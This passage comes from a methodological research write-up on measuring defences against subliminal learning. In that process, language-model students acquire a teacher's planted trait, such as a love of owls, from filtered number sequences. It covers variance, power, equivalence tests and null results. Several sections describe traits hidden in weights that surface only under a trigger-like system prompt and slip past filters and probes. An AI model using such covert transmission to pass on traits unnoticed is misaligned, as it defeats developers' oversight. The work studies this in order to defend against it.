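| 5 datasets, 1 student each, 50 × 100 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 18 | 0.06 | 6.1 points |
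| 5 datasets, 1 student each, 200 × 25 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 4.9 points |

Ten times as many answers make no visible difference to the error. Extra students trained on the same dataset help only a little, because they all share that dataset's peculiarities. The last row has as many answers as the row above it but spreads them over more prompts, which lowers the error.

Even for a single student, the answers are not independent, since some prompts bring out the trait far more than others. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a love of owls down a chain of ten students, each trained on numbers the previous one generated. They asked each student 20 questions, three times each. One of the final students mentioned owls in 12 of its 60 answers. Treating these answers as independent gives a 95% interval of 10% to 30%. The researchers instead resampled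 whole prompts and got 7% to 35%, about the precision that 31 independent answers would give.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a similar adjustment for any test whose questions come in related groups. On one reading-comprehension test, the adjustment tripled the standard error.

### Datasets can vary more than training runs

The best evidence on the first two terms comes from Nief and colleagues, who separately varied the seed for generating the data and the seed for training the student. In Qwen students trained on number sequences, the data seed explained most of the variance in transmission and the training seed much less. They show this in a chart but give no estimates of the two variances, and the result may not hold for ordinary text or other models. Still, training five students on one dataset may repeat only the step that varies least.

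One plausible reason is that a dataset is a random sample of the teacher's output. By chance, it will contain too many of some numbers and too few of others, and every student trained on it learns from the same imbalance. Long and Paulo's experiment with masked random numbers showed that the choice of numbers alone can shift a preference substantially.

If fine-tuning plants the trait, results also vary with the teacher. Vo and colleagues made eight owl-loving teachers by the same recipe, changing only the random seed. All eight named owls in every test answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the format filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers wrote words where they should have written only numbers. Vo and colleagues trained students on everything that passed, so the size of the training set depended on the teacher's seed. With 30,000 sequences per teacher,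 it would range from about 440 to about 29,000. Cloud and colleagues avoided this by drawing the same number of examples for every student.

Work outside subliminal learning also finds large differences between training runs. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of the same method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics test, while sampling new answers from one trained model typically changed its score by about 0.6 points. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared 25 training runs of an image generator and found that retraining changed a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as generating new images did.

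The spread between seeds also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with LoRA varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe, but the models from all three seeds learned to reason entirely in Greek. An experimenter therefore has to measure the spread for the specific trait being tested.

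The next table shows how many repetitions several studies used.

| Study | Repetitions of each condition | Test of each student |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Choi (judges) | 8 to 28 matched pairs of students | Probabilities of two animal names |
| Nief and colleagues | 6 data seeds | 50 prompts × 100 answers |
| Van der Weijden and colleagues | 5 students | 50 prompts × 100 answers |
| Yanagisawa and colleagues | 3 seeds | 50 prompts, probabilities |
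| Liu and colleagues | 3 students | 8 prompts × 20 answers |
| Vo and colleagues | 3 chains, each with its own teacher | 20 prompts × 3 answers |
| Draganov and colleagues | 1 student | About 50 prompts × 1 answer |
| König and colleagues | 1 student | 100 prompts × 1 answer |

### A 20-point fall in one student

One result from *Phantom Transfer* shows how much a single repetition leaves open. After random removal of 10% of the data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of 50 answers. After another model paraphrased the data, it did so in 44%. The standard error of the difference is:

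√(0.64 × 0.36/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50) = 0.098

The estimated fall is therefore 0.20, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.39. Paraphrasing may have stopped most of the transmission or almost none of it. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, which would widen it.

Draganov and colleagues did not repeat each condition five times because of the cost, but they did run something close to a repetition. For each of the 16 combinations of student and trait, they trained one student on the full dataset and another on a random 90% of it. The two students should show the trait at almost the same rate. For three of the four student models, the pairs differed by about as much as two samples of 50 answers would by chance. For OLMo-2, the differences were 22, 2, 33 and 22 points, far more than sampling can explain. Across all 16 pairs, training runs appear to vary with a standard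 deviation of about 7.6 points. Including this variation widens the interval for the fall to between −0.08 and 0.48, so it no longer excludes zero. Even this wider interval leaves out the variation between datasets, because both students in each pair learned from the same teacher's output.

Across all 16 cells, paraphrasing lowered the rate by 20 points on average, and the rate fell in 15 of them. The four students for each trait share one dataset, so the cells are not 16 independent repetitions. Averaging within each trait leaves four repetitions, with falls of 23, 32, 20 and 5 points and a 95% interval from 2 to 38 points. Treating the cells as independent would narrow that interval to 11 to 28 points. Paraphrasing probably helps on average, but the evidence is much weaker than 16 training runs per condition might suggest.

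Draganov and colleagues also report the variance of the rates under each defence. This variance mostly reflects differences between students and traits, for instance between Reagan in Gemma-3 and Stalin in OLMo-2. It doesn't show how much any one rate would change if they repeated the experiment.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

Suppose that each group has n students, each trained on its own dataset, and that students in a group vary with standard deviation s. The smallest difference that the test will detect with 80% power is approximately:

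δ = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s × √(2/n)

The two t values are percentiles of Student's t-distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. They replace the 1.96 and 0.84 used above because an experimenter with few students has to estimate s from those students, and the estimate may be inaccurate. The next table gives the result for two values of s.

| Students per group | δ as a multiple of s | s = 5 points | s = 10 points | s = 10, without the correction |
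|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.04 | 15 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| 5 | 2.02 | 10 points | 20 points | 18 points |
| 10 | 1.33 | 7 points | 13 points | 13 points |
| 20 | 0.91 | 5 points | 9 points | 9 points |

A spread of 10 points is realistic, since Kitkana and Arora found that much among their digit classifiers, although Liu and colleagues report only 2.4 points among three undefended students and 5.3 among three defended ones. With three students per group and a spread of 10 points, a test would often fail to detect a defence that removes 20 points of a 40-point effect.

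The formula assumes that the students' rates roughly follow a bell curve. When transmission is closer to all or nothing, as it sometimes is, a test based on ranks is safer. But with three students per group, a rank test cannot reach the 5% level. There are 20 ways to divide six students into two groups of three, and in two of them every student in one group scores above every student in the other. Chance alone would therefore separate the groups completely 10% of the time. This falls to 2.9% with four students per group and 0.8% with five. Whatever the test, the experimenter should publish every student's rate as well as the averages.

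Miller gives a different formula, for comparing two particular models on n questions:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n]

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per question, and the two σ² terms are the variances of those answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited sampling would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the variation between questions remains. The formula helps in choosing how to test each student, but it has no term for training, so a test based on it can show that two students differ without showing that the defence caused the difference.

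Miller recommends reading the probability of an answer directly where possible, because this removes the answer term. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, is not a good substitute because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

Miller's intervals rely on the normal approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider this approximation unsafe for fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse with fewer questions, and bootstrapping (recalculating the result on random resamples of the data) does not solve it. For a single rate, they recommend Wilson intervals, which allow for small samples, or Bayesian intervals.

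For the GPT-4.1 comparison, Wilson's method gives an interval of 1–37 points instead of 1–39, so with 50 questions and rates near one half, the choice of method matters far less than the missing repetitions. The warning about the normal approximation matters more for the number of students. The approximation is already doubtful for 100 questions and is much worse for three or five students, so the t values are necessary.

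### Pairing students and prompts

Asking every student the same prompts makes a comparison more precise without requiring more data. If a prompt tends to make every student mention owls, its effect largely cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from another's. By Miller's formula, using the same prompts halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores vary equally between prompts and have a correlation of 0.5. The experimenter has to calculate the difference for each prompt, then average these differences and base the standard error on them, because the two groups' separate standard errors don't reflect the gain in precision.

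Defended and undefended students can also share datasets. With the invented figures from the first table, a test with five unpaired students per group can detect a difference of 20 points. If the experimenter instead trains one defended and one undefended student on each of five datasets, and the dataset affects both equally, its effect cancels out and the smallest detectable difference falls to about 9 points.

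Pairing by dataset helps most when the defence does little. A defence that removes nearly all of the trait also removes most of the variation that the datasets cause, so little remains in the defended student to cancel the variation in its undefended partner. Clean controls can't share a dataset with trait students because their data comes from a different teacher, but they can still share the teacher's prompts and the training seed, as Kim and Choi's paired students did.

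### The uncertainty of a ratio

The residual fraction R = (D − C)/(U − C) contains chance errors from three groups. If the groups are independent and the denominator is well above zero, its standard error is approximately:

SE(R) = √[SE(D)² + R² SE(U)² + (1 − R)² SE(C)²] / (U − C)

A good defence makes R small, so R² almost eliminates the undefended students' contribution. An experimenter who expects a small residual fraction should therefore spend most of the budget on defended students and clean controls. The experimenter needs undefended students mainly to check that the trait transmits and to measure how strongly.

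The approximation fails for the small denominators described earlier. At the mildest steering that König and colleagues tried on Qwen, one extra unsafe response each from teacher and student gave a transfer ratio of 1, which looks like complete transfer. Simulation is safer in such cases. The experimenter draws many plausible values for each group's average, calculates the ratio for each draw, and reports the range that contains the middle 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the same approach for other scores that are not simple averages. If the undefended excess could plausibly be zero, the range will be very wide, and the experimenter should report only the difference in percentage points.

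### Testing many traits

An experimenter who tests a useless defence on 16 animals at the 5% level has a 56% chance of at least one false finding, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 16. With five students per group and a spread of 10 points, this correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 20 to about 32 points. Controlling the false-discovery rate, as Kim and Choi did, is less strict because it limits the share of findings that are false instead of the chance of any false finding. A third option is to name one main result in advance, such as the average residual transmission over all 16 animals, and treat the results for individual animals as exploratory.

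A claim about traits in general requires testing a sample of traits. Draganov and colleagues planted preferences for 30 public figures and found that transmission strength varied unpredictably between figures, although preferences for figures the student already favoured tended to transmit more strongly. Repeating a test 20 times with a single trait, such as a preference for owls, doesn't measure this variation. With a few students per trait, adding traits is usually more useful than adding students.

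An experimenter can reasonably test a defence only on traits known to transmit, since the others give it nothing to stop, but should choose those traits using different students from those in the main test. Suppose that 16 traits each raise the rate by 20 points and that each measured rise has a chance error of 10 points. If the experimenter keeps the four traits with the highest measurements, those measurements will average about 32 points by luck. If the defence is useless, newly trained defended students will still show the true rise of 20 points. The residual fraction will then be 20/32, or 63%, and the defence will appear to have stopped over a third of the transmission. Training new undefended students for the chosen traits removes this bias.

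The same applies to choosing training settings. The text of Nief and colleagues' paper gives 64 as the best LoRA rank for transmitting a preference for eagles, but an appendix table shows 35.3% at rank 64 and 71.9% at rank 128. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because much of those teachers' data passed the filter, and they say their results describe those three chains, not a typical teacher.

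Filling in only part of the confusion matrix, as suggested earlier for long lists of traits, costs little precision if the experimenter rotates the other traits so that each appears equally often. (Favourite animals don't need this, because the experimenter can search one set of answers for every animal's name.) If each of m students is scored on k traits and the errors in the cells are independent, the variance of γ, the extra amount by which students acquire their own teacher's trait, is:

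Var(γ) = σ² × k / [m(k − 1)]

With 16 traits, the full matrix has 256 cells and gives a variance of σ²/15. Scoring each student on four traits takes 64 cells and gives a variance of σ²/12, which makes the standard error 12% larger. This reduces only the amount of testing, since the experimenter still has to train all 16 students.

### A budget for detecting one tenth

Suppose clean controls name owls in 5% of their answers and undefended students in 45%, a gap of 40 percentage points. With a residual fraction of one tenth, defended students name owls in 9% of their answers, 4 points more than clean controls. If the measured rates in both of these groups have a spread of 4 points, the formula gives 17 students per group for 80% power.

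The number depends heavily on how strongly the trait transmits.

| Undefended excess | One tenth of it | Students per group, spread of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 8 points | 6 |
| 40 points | 4 points | 17 |
| 20 points | 2 points | 64 |
| 10 points | 1 point | 253 |

Using a trait that transmits twice as strongly reduces the number of students needed far more than any refinement of the statistics, as long as the undefended rate stays below the ceiling. The spread matters just as much. With an excess of 40 points, a test needs 6 students per group if the spread is 2 points and 100 if it is 10 points.

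The main test for an excess of 40 points could look like this:

| Group | Datasets | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Defended students | 17 from the owl-loving teacher | 17 |
| Clean controls with the defence | 17 from the clean teacher | 17 |
| Undefended students | 5 of the owl-loving teacher's 17 | 5 |
| Ordinary clean controls | 5 of the clean teacher's 17 | 5 |
| **Total** | **34** | **44** |

If undefended students have a spread of 10 points, the standard error of the residual fraction is about 0.036. A measured fraction of 0.10 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.17.

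Each student could answer 200 prompts five times. At a rate of 9%, these 1,000 answers leave a sampling error of about 0.9 points per student, which is small next to the spread of 4 points between students. With only 50 answers, the sampling error would be about 4 points, and the test would need roughly 30 students per group instead of 17. Collecting more than 1,000 answers would barely reduce the number of students needed.

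This budget supports a conclusion only about those 200 prompts. If the true residual has a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts, generalising to other questions of the same kind would take about 23 students per group.

The experimenter also needs a pilot to find a trait that transmits and to estimate the spread. Five undefended students, five defended students and five clean controls with the defence would be a reasonable minimum. The true spread could be almost twice the estimate from two groups of five, in which case the main test would need about 59 students in each of the two large groups.

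All of this is feasible with small open-weight models. Nief and colleagues needed just under an hour on one GPU, the kind of processor used to train these models, to generate a dataset, train a student and test it. At that rate, the pilot and the main test would take about 60 GPU-hours, or about 145 if the spread were twice as large. Any computation the defence itself requires would be extra.

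## What does a null result show?

A null result shows at most that a trait appears less often than some limit under the conditions tested. Reports of defences often confuse three claims: that the experimenter found no significant difference between defended students and clean controls, that any remaining difference is smaller than a stated limit, and that the trait is absent. An experimenter who tests very few students may find no significant difference even when a real one exists. Showing that the difference is below a limit requires a test that could detect a difference that large. No set of questions can show that the trait is absent, because some prompts will always be untested.

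### No significant difference, or a small one?

An ordinary significance test assumes that the defended students and the clean controls have the same trait rate, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small or noisy experiment rarely provides enough evidence to reject it. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as some limit, so the experimenter needs enough evidence to show that it is smaller. For a defence, usually only the upper limit matters. The experimenter calculates the highest residual transmission compatible with the data at 95% confidence and checks whether it is below that limit.

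In the table, the limit is 4 percentage points, one tenth of an undefended excess of 40 points. The results are invented.

| Students per group | Spread between students | Measured difference | 95% interval | One-sided upper limit | Significant? | Below 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 points | 1 point | −22 to 24 | 18 | No | Not shown |
| 17 | 4 points | 1 point | −1.8 to 3.8 | 3.3 | No | Yes |
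| 50 | 4 points | 2 points | 0.4 to 3.6 | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 17 | 4 points | 5 points | 2.2 to 7.8 | 7.3 | Yes | Not shown |

The tests with 3 and 17 students both measured a difference of 1 point, which was not significant. But the result with 3 students is also compatible with a defence that lets through almost half of the trait. The test with 50 students detected a difference and showed that it is small, so a significant result can be stronger evidence that a defence works than a null result.

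Vo and colleagues took three samples of 444 number sequences from an owl-loving teacher and trained a student on each. The students mentioned owls in 7 of 180 answers (3.9%) and the base model in 6 of 240 (2.5%), not a significant difference (p = 0.21). A student trained on the teacher's full set of about 19,700 sequences mentioned owls in 22 of 60 answers (37%). Even if every answer is independent, the upper limit for the small datasets is 4.3 percentage points above the base model, about an eighth of the increase seen with the full set. The experiment shows that less data transmits less of the trait, but not that 444 sequences transmit none of it.

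### Fixing the limit beforehand

The experimenter has to choose the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always find one that the defence passes. Someone who got the upper limit of 18 points in the table could decide that anything under 20 points is negligible. They could likewise choose whichever scale (percentage points or log-odds), questions and stage of training suited the defence, so the plan should fix these too.

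The right limit depends on the trait. One tenth of the undefended excess may be reasonable for a favourite animal, but for harmful answers the limit should probably be an absolute rate that the developer would accept in use. An experimenter who did not set a limit in advance can still publish the upper end of the interval and let readers judge it.

Equivalence tests usually need large groups. With a spread of 4 points, a test needs about 14 students per group to have an 80% chance of showing that residual transmission is below 4 points, assuming the defence leaves none. If the defence leaves 2 points, the test needs about 50 students per group.

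### Why an equivalence test needs a positive control

An experiment that could never have detected the trait will easily pass an equivalence test. If a trait doesn't transmit in the chosen setup, defended students and clean controls will have nearly the same low rate, and the interval will be narrow, with an upper limit close to zero. For example, Liu and colleagues' Llama students hardly ever gave misaligned answers, with or without the defence.

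Undefended students protect against this mistake only if they go through the same procedure as the defended ones, including the same system prompt during testing. The strength of their trait also matters, because a group that names owls in 45% of its answers shows only that the questions can bring out a strong preference. A weak preference might appear only in answers to other questions. The experimenter could add a weaker positive control by mixing trait-carrying data with clean data until undefended students exceed the clean controls by only a few points. If the test misses that difference, it would also miss residual transmission of the same size.

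### Zero out of how many?

Sometimes the students never show the trait at all. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing it in none of n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero in 60 answers means that the rate is probably below 5%, and zero in 300 means that it is probably below 1%. To show that a dangerous behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 answers, the experimenter would need 30,000 answers without a single case. (Vo and colleagues' untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, for which they give a limit of 1.3%. Their method, Wilson's, belongs to a two-sided interval and is slightly stricter.)

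The rule assumes independent answers, and repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent. A prompt that does not bring out the trait once will probably not bring it out the next time either. If each prompt has k answers and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is ρ, the number of independent answers that they are worth is roughly:

n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Suppose that ρ is 0.5, which is close to what Vo and colleagues' owl data imply. Sixty answers from 20 prompts are then only as informative as 30 independent answers, and the limit is 10% instead of 5%. Three hundred answers from the same 20 prompts are equivalent to only about 38 independent answers, which gives a limit of 8%. Collecting five times as many answers therefore lowers the limit by only 2 points, whereas using 300 different prompts once each would lower it to 1%.

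ρ can't be estimated from a result that is all zeros. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resample is also all zeros and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The experimenter can estimate ρ from the undefended students or, more cautiously, count each prompt only once. With 20 prompts, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 15%.

The limit also applies only to the students tested. If five defended students all show no trace of the trait, up to 45% of future students could still show it. (This figure is exact, because 3/n is a poor approximation for so few students.) Missed cases also raise the limit. If a judge model recognises only 80% of the answers that show the trait, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 independent answers.

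### When the training settings cause the null

Several published null results disappeared when other researchers changed the setup. The best-known involve the rank of the LoRA correction. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number sequences at ten ranks and found that transmission rose and then fell as the rank increased. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned the planted animal.

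| Rank | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 39.0 |
| 16 | 22.0 | 29.8 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.3 |
| 64 | 46.3 | 10.6 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| 512 | 10.3 | 1.8 |

The effect vanished under full fine-tuning. An experimenter who tested only rank 128 would have concluded that a preference for wolves transmits strongly and a preference for cats does not transmit. At rank 8, both transmit, and the preference for cats transmits more strongly.

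The low trait rates at low ranks may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, but lower ranks need larger steps under their scaling of the LoRA correction. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transmission was instead strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256 for all four animals they tried. They excluded students whose writing had become incoherent, then reported each rank's results at the learning rate that brought out the trait most. This probably overstates the typical trait rate, but it is a fair way to test whether a given rank can transmit the trait.

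The low rates at high ranks don't show that the data lacked the trait either. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, students at ranks 128 and 256 barely acquired a preference for cats from 10,000 examples. When the researchers added a tuned penalty on the size of the weights, students trained on the same data at these ranks preferred cats about as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 student, or more strongly.

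Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, describe another way to restore transmission. They gave a group of AI agents a short introduction to subliminal learning and let them choose and run experiments without internet access. The agents also found that transmission rises and then falls as rank increases. They then trained a rank-128 student with LoRA in only the first 14 layers, and the preference for cats returned. This student assigned "cat" a higher probability than either the base model or a student with rank-128 LoRA in every layer. One possible reason is that changes to the later layers interfere with what the early layers have learned.

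Whether a high-rank student shows the trait can also depend on how the trait is measured. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes students based on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, that were trained on 100,000 number sequences. Training raised the log-probability of the planted answer by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, and all 12 students showed an increase at both ranks. The increase at rank 256 makes the answer about 30 times as likely. This result is compatible with that of Nief and colleagues, who used a different model and a tenth of the data, and who counted sampled answers, where a large change in a small probability may never show up.

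Vo and colleagues nearly attributed a null result to LoRA rank by mistake. They fine-tuned two more owl-loving teachers with larger LoRA corrections, one of them at rank 64. Both teachers named owls in every test answer, but students trained in the same way on their numbers did so in only 1 of 60 and 0 of 60 answers. However, these teachers often wrote about owls instead of numbers, so the filter had removed 85% and 94% of their data. To separate the possible causes, the researchers drew 4,467 sequences, as many as the rank-64 teacher had left, from an ordinary teacher's data. Students trained on these mentioned owls in 15.0% of their answers at the usual rank of 16 and 12.8% at rank 64. The student's rank therefore made little difference, and the null result came from something about the rank-64 teacher's surviving data.

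### Artefact or mechanism?

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA that depends on particular settings, and is therefore an unreliable way for a trait to pass between models. Blank and colleagues also saw no transmission under full fine-tuning, in models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. In their steering-vector account, however, full fine-tuning makes the student learn the teacher's vector more weakly, so the change in behaviour is too small to notice.

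They tested this with teachers that had strong steering vectors, such as one for pirate talk. Fully fine-tuned students still shifted towards every trait, though less than LoRA students. The cosine similarity between the student's shift in activations and the teacher's vector was above 0.3 for all traits, compared with above 0.5 for LoRA students. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, because the fully fine-tuned students were trained for three passes through the data instead of ten, and at one tenth of the learning rate.

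Later data settled part of the dispute. Feng and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned students do acquire the trait, but need orders of magnitude more unique examples than rank-2 students. Repeating a small dataset more often did not have the same effect. If "artefact" means that the trait transfers only with LoRA, this result refutes the claim that transfer is an artefact. It fits better with Blank and colleagues' view that full fine-tuning weakens the process without preventing it.

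However, not all of Blank and colleagues' own null results have held up. They found that plain gradient descent does not transmit the trait, even when they matched its training loss to Adam's. Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent transmits the trait about as well as an adaptive optimiser does, and Feng and colleagues found that it transmits the trait with enough data.

The effect can still be called an "artefact" in a weaker sense, since small changes in the setup can determine whether an experimenter sees it. That fragility is little comfort to developers, because a null result from full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is no reason to expect a null result when full fine-tuning uses a million.

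### When the test prompt causes the null

Qwen models have a default system prompt that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Students in most experiments see it in every training example, although it has nothing to do with the trait. Nief and colleagues trained each student of a wolf-loving teacher with this prompt, a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, or an empty prompt. They then tested each student with all three. The table shows how often rank-32 students mentioned wolves.

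| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | **50.4%** | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | **16.0%** | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | **95.7%** |

Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves almost every time when tested with that prompt, but hardly ever when tested with the Qwen prompt. A developer who changed the system prompt between training and testing could easily conclude that a useless defence had worked.

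The other cells are harder to interpret because Nief and colleagues give a single rate for the untrained model, 8.9%, for all three test prompts. The 19.9% in the top row is well above that figure but may not reflect partial transmission. Rank-2 students, which did not acquire the trait even with matching prompts, mentioned wolves 16.8% of the time under the ChatGPT prompt, so the untrained model probably mentions them about as often under that prompt. Clean controls tested with each prompt would show how much of each rate comes from the teacher.

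Using the same prompt in training and testing also does not guarantee transmission. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, rank-8 students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers but cats in only 0.6%. The best context varies by animal, as does the best rank.

Nief and colleagues traced the dependence on context to particular tokens by switching the LoRA correction on and off at individual tokens as the student answered. When the correction was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, students kept most of their preference for cats or eagles. When it was active everywhere else, they lost nearly all of it. The student seems to have attached the preference to a word that appeared in every training example. A student trained with an empty system prompt can still attach it to the formatting tokens that surround each message. When the researchers removed those tokens too, the effect disappeared.

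The result also depends on how the question is asked. Egan and colleagues trained students on two datasets of step-by-step reasoning, and the students' animal preferences looked weak when tested with the usual questions. The preferences became stronger when the researchers added an instruction to reason step by step, as the students had done in training.

### Ten generations of owls

In September 2026, Vo and colleagues reported the most thorough study so far of a trait that is present in one context and apparently gone in another. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to express a love of owls, using 90 questions and answers for each. Only these three teachers were trained on text about owls. Each teacher started a lineage by generating 30,000 number sequences. The researchers discarded any that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. That student then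 generated the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations.

The researchers asked every model 20 questions that invite it to choose an animal. They asked each question three times, using Qwen's default system prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned owls.

| Lineage | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 100% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Seed 2 | 100% | 58.3% | 18.3% |
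| Seed 7 | 100% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| **All three** | **100%** | **55.6%** | **21.1%** |

The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the trait clearly survived ten rounds of training on numbers. The rate fell by 44 percentage points in the first step, more than in the nine later steps together. That was also the only step at which the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The rate then fell by about a tenth of its value per generation, and more slowly towards the end.

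It is unclear whether the rate would eventually reach zero. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the ten averages slightly better than one that falls to zero, but the measured rate was already below 23% at generation ten. The averages are also not independent, because each generation learned from the one before.

The choice of lineages limits how far the percentages generalize. The researchers had picked only seed 0 in advance and chose the other two because so much of those teachers' data passed the filter. A lineage from a teacher that lost nearly all of its data might end at the first step. The study therefore shows that a trait can persist for ten generations, but it doesn't show that traits usually do. Selection is less of a concern for comparisons within a lineage, and seed 0 behaved much like the other two.

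Vo and colleagues then tested the generation-ten students with an empty system prompt, and none mentioned owls in any of their 60 answers. A higher sampling temperature made no difference. Generation-one students had mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers under the empty prompt, so the behaviour had not faded gradually over the generations.

The original teachers, used as a positive control, still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers with the empty system prompt, so the questions and the keyword search worked in that context. None of the 20 prompts brought out the trait in the students there. Counting each prompt once, that result is compatible with up to 16% of such prompts bringing it out. With the default system prompt, 30% to 45% of the prompts brought out the trait at least once. The difference between the two contexts is therefore real, but 20 prompts are too few to show that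 the rate under the empty system prompt is close to zero.

### From a probe to a trait

The researchers also looked for the trait in the students' activations. For each teacher, they calculated the average shift in activations between the base model and the fine-tuned teacher. They then measured how far each student's activations had moved in the same direction. To keep the test independent, they scored each lineage using a direction from the other two lineages' teachers.

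With the default system prompt, generation-ten students moved 58% as far as their teachers but mentioned owls only 21% as often. With the empty prompt, they moved 26% to 29% as far, and the score was positive on all 20 prompts in all three lineages. Vo and colleagues conclude that a trait can be present internally without appearing in behaviour.

Two control lineages support this, and both scored close to zero under the empty prompt. One began with a base model without the owl preference. The other began with a teacher that had the preference but mostly wrote words, so only 444 of its sequences passed the filter and the trait did not reach its students.

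But the same failed lineage scored between 25 and 31 on the probe's own scale with the default prompt, and the successful lineages scored between 26 and 31 with the empty prompt. A lineage that never passed on the behaviour can therefore produce a score of this size. Both groups of students may have a faint preference for owls that does not show in their answers, or the probe may be measuring something else.

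The probe could easily measure something other than a preference for owls, because its direction contains everything that fine-tuning changed in the teachers, including their habit of answering in one or two enthusiastic sentences. When the researchers tried a direction derived only from the base model's activations on questions about owls, the scores of two of the three lineages at generation ten were indistinguishable from zero. A direction that contrasts owls with dolphins gave positive scores, but so did a decoy that contrasts one set of dolphin questions with another. A better control would be a direction from teachers fine-tuned by the same recipe to love dolphins. If owl students scored just as high on it, the probe would not be specific to owls.

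Steering provides stronger evidence. Vo and colleagues measured how the activations of generation-ten students differed from the base model's under the default prompt, then added that difference to the untrained base model's activations. With this addition, the base model mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers under the default prompt and 18.9% under the empty prompt, where the students themselves never mentioned them. The same procedure with students from the two control lineages produced no mentions of owls. The difference between student and base model therefore contains something specific enough to make the base model mention owls.

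This does not show that the preference is active in the students under the empty prompt. The researchers measured the difference under the default prompt, where the students show a preference for owls, so the difference should be expected to contain that preference. The added vector was also very large, at 93% of the average length of the model's activations in that layer. At half that strength, the rates under the empty prompt were between 5% and 8%. At full strength, they ranged from 7% to 35% across lineages, so the average depends heavily on one lineage.

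The simplest explanation is that the preference is stored in the students' weights but depends on the default prompt to appear, much as a backdoor depends on its trigger. The probe is hardly necessary for this conclusion, since the same students mention owls in a fifth of their answers when the prompt is restored. Testing a student in several contexts can reveal more than a positive probe score in one. A probe is most useful as a warning to look further, and even that use is limited, since Vo and colleagues needed the teachers and knowledge of the trait to build theirs.

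### What a null result has to rule out

Before crediting a null result to the defence, the experimenter should rule out other explanations. Most of the checks below only involve asking existing students more questions, but checks on the data or the training settings require training new students.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The test was too small | Calculate the upper limit of residual transmission and compare it with the limit set in advance |
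| The teacher hardly has the trait | Ask the teacher the test questions |
| Too little data passed the filter | Train all groups on the same number of examples |
| The trait does not transmit in this setup | Train undefended students with the same rank, learning rate and amount of data |
| The defence blocked the trait only at these settings | Repeat the test at the settings that transmit most strongly |
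| The system prompt differs from the one in training | Test all groups with the training prompt, an empty prompt and an unrelated one |
| The questions do not bring out the trait | Add everyday requests and questions in the format of the training data |
| The scoring misses the trait | Read a sample of the answers scored as negative, and look for near misses such as "wolverine" for "wolf" |
| The change is too small to appear in sampled answers | Measure the probability of the trait answer directly |
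| The defence damaged the student | Report the share of valid, coherent answers |
| The trait peaked earlier or is only delayed | Measure throughout training, and again after further training without the defence |
| The behaviour needs a trigger | Test with and without the planted trigger |

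## Do planted traits predict how unplanned traits spread?

Planted traits are a good guide to whether traits can pass between models and survive filtering, but they are poor predictors of how strongly a particular trait will pass. A defence that works against a planted preference for an animal may also do much less against a disposition that training has built into the teacher.

### The case for a common process

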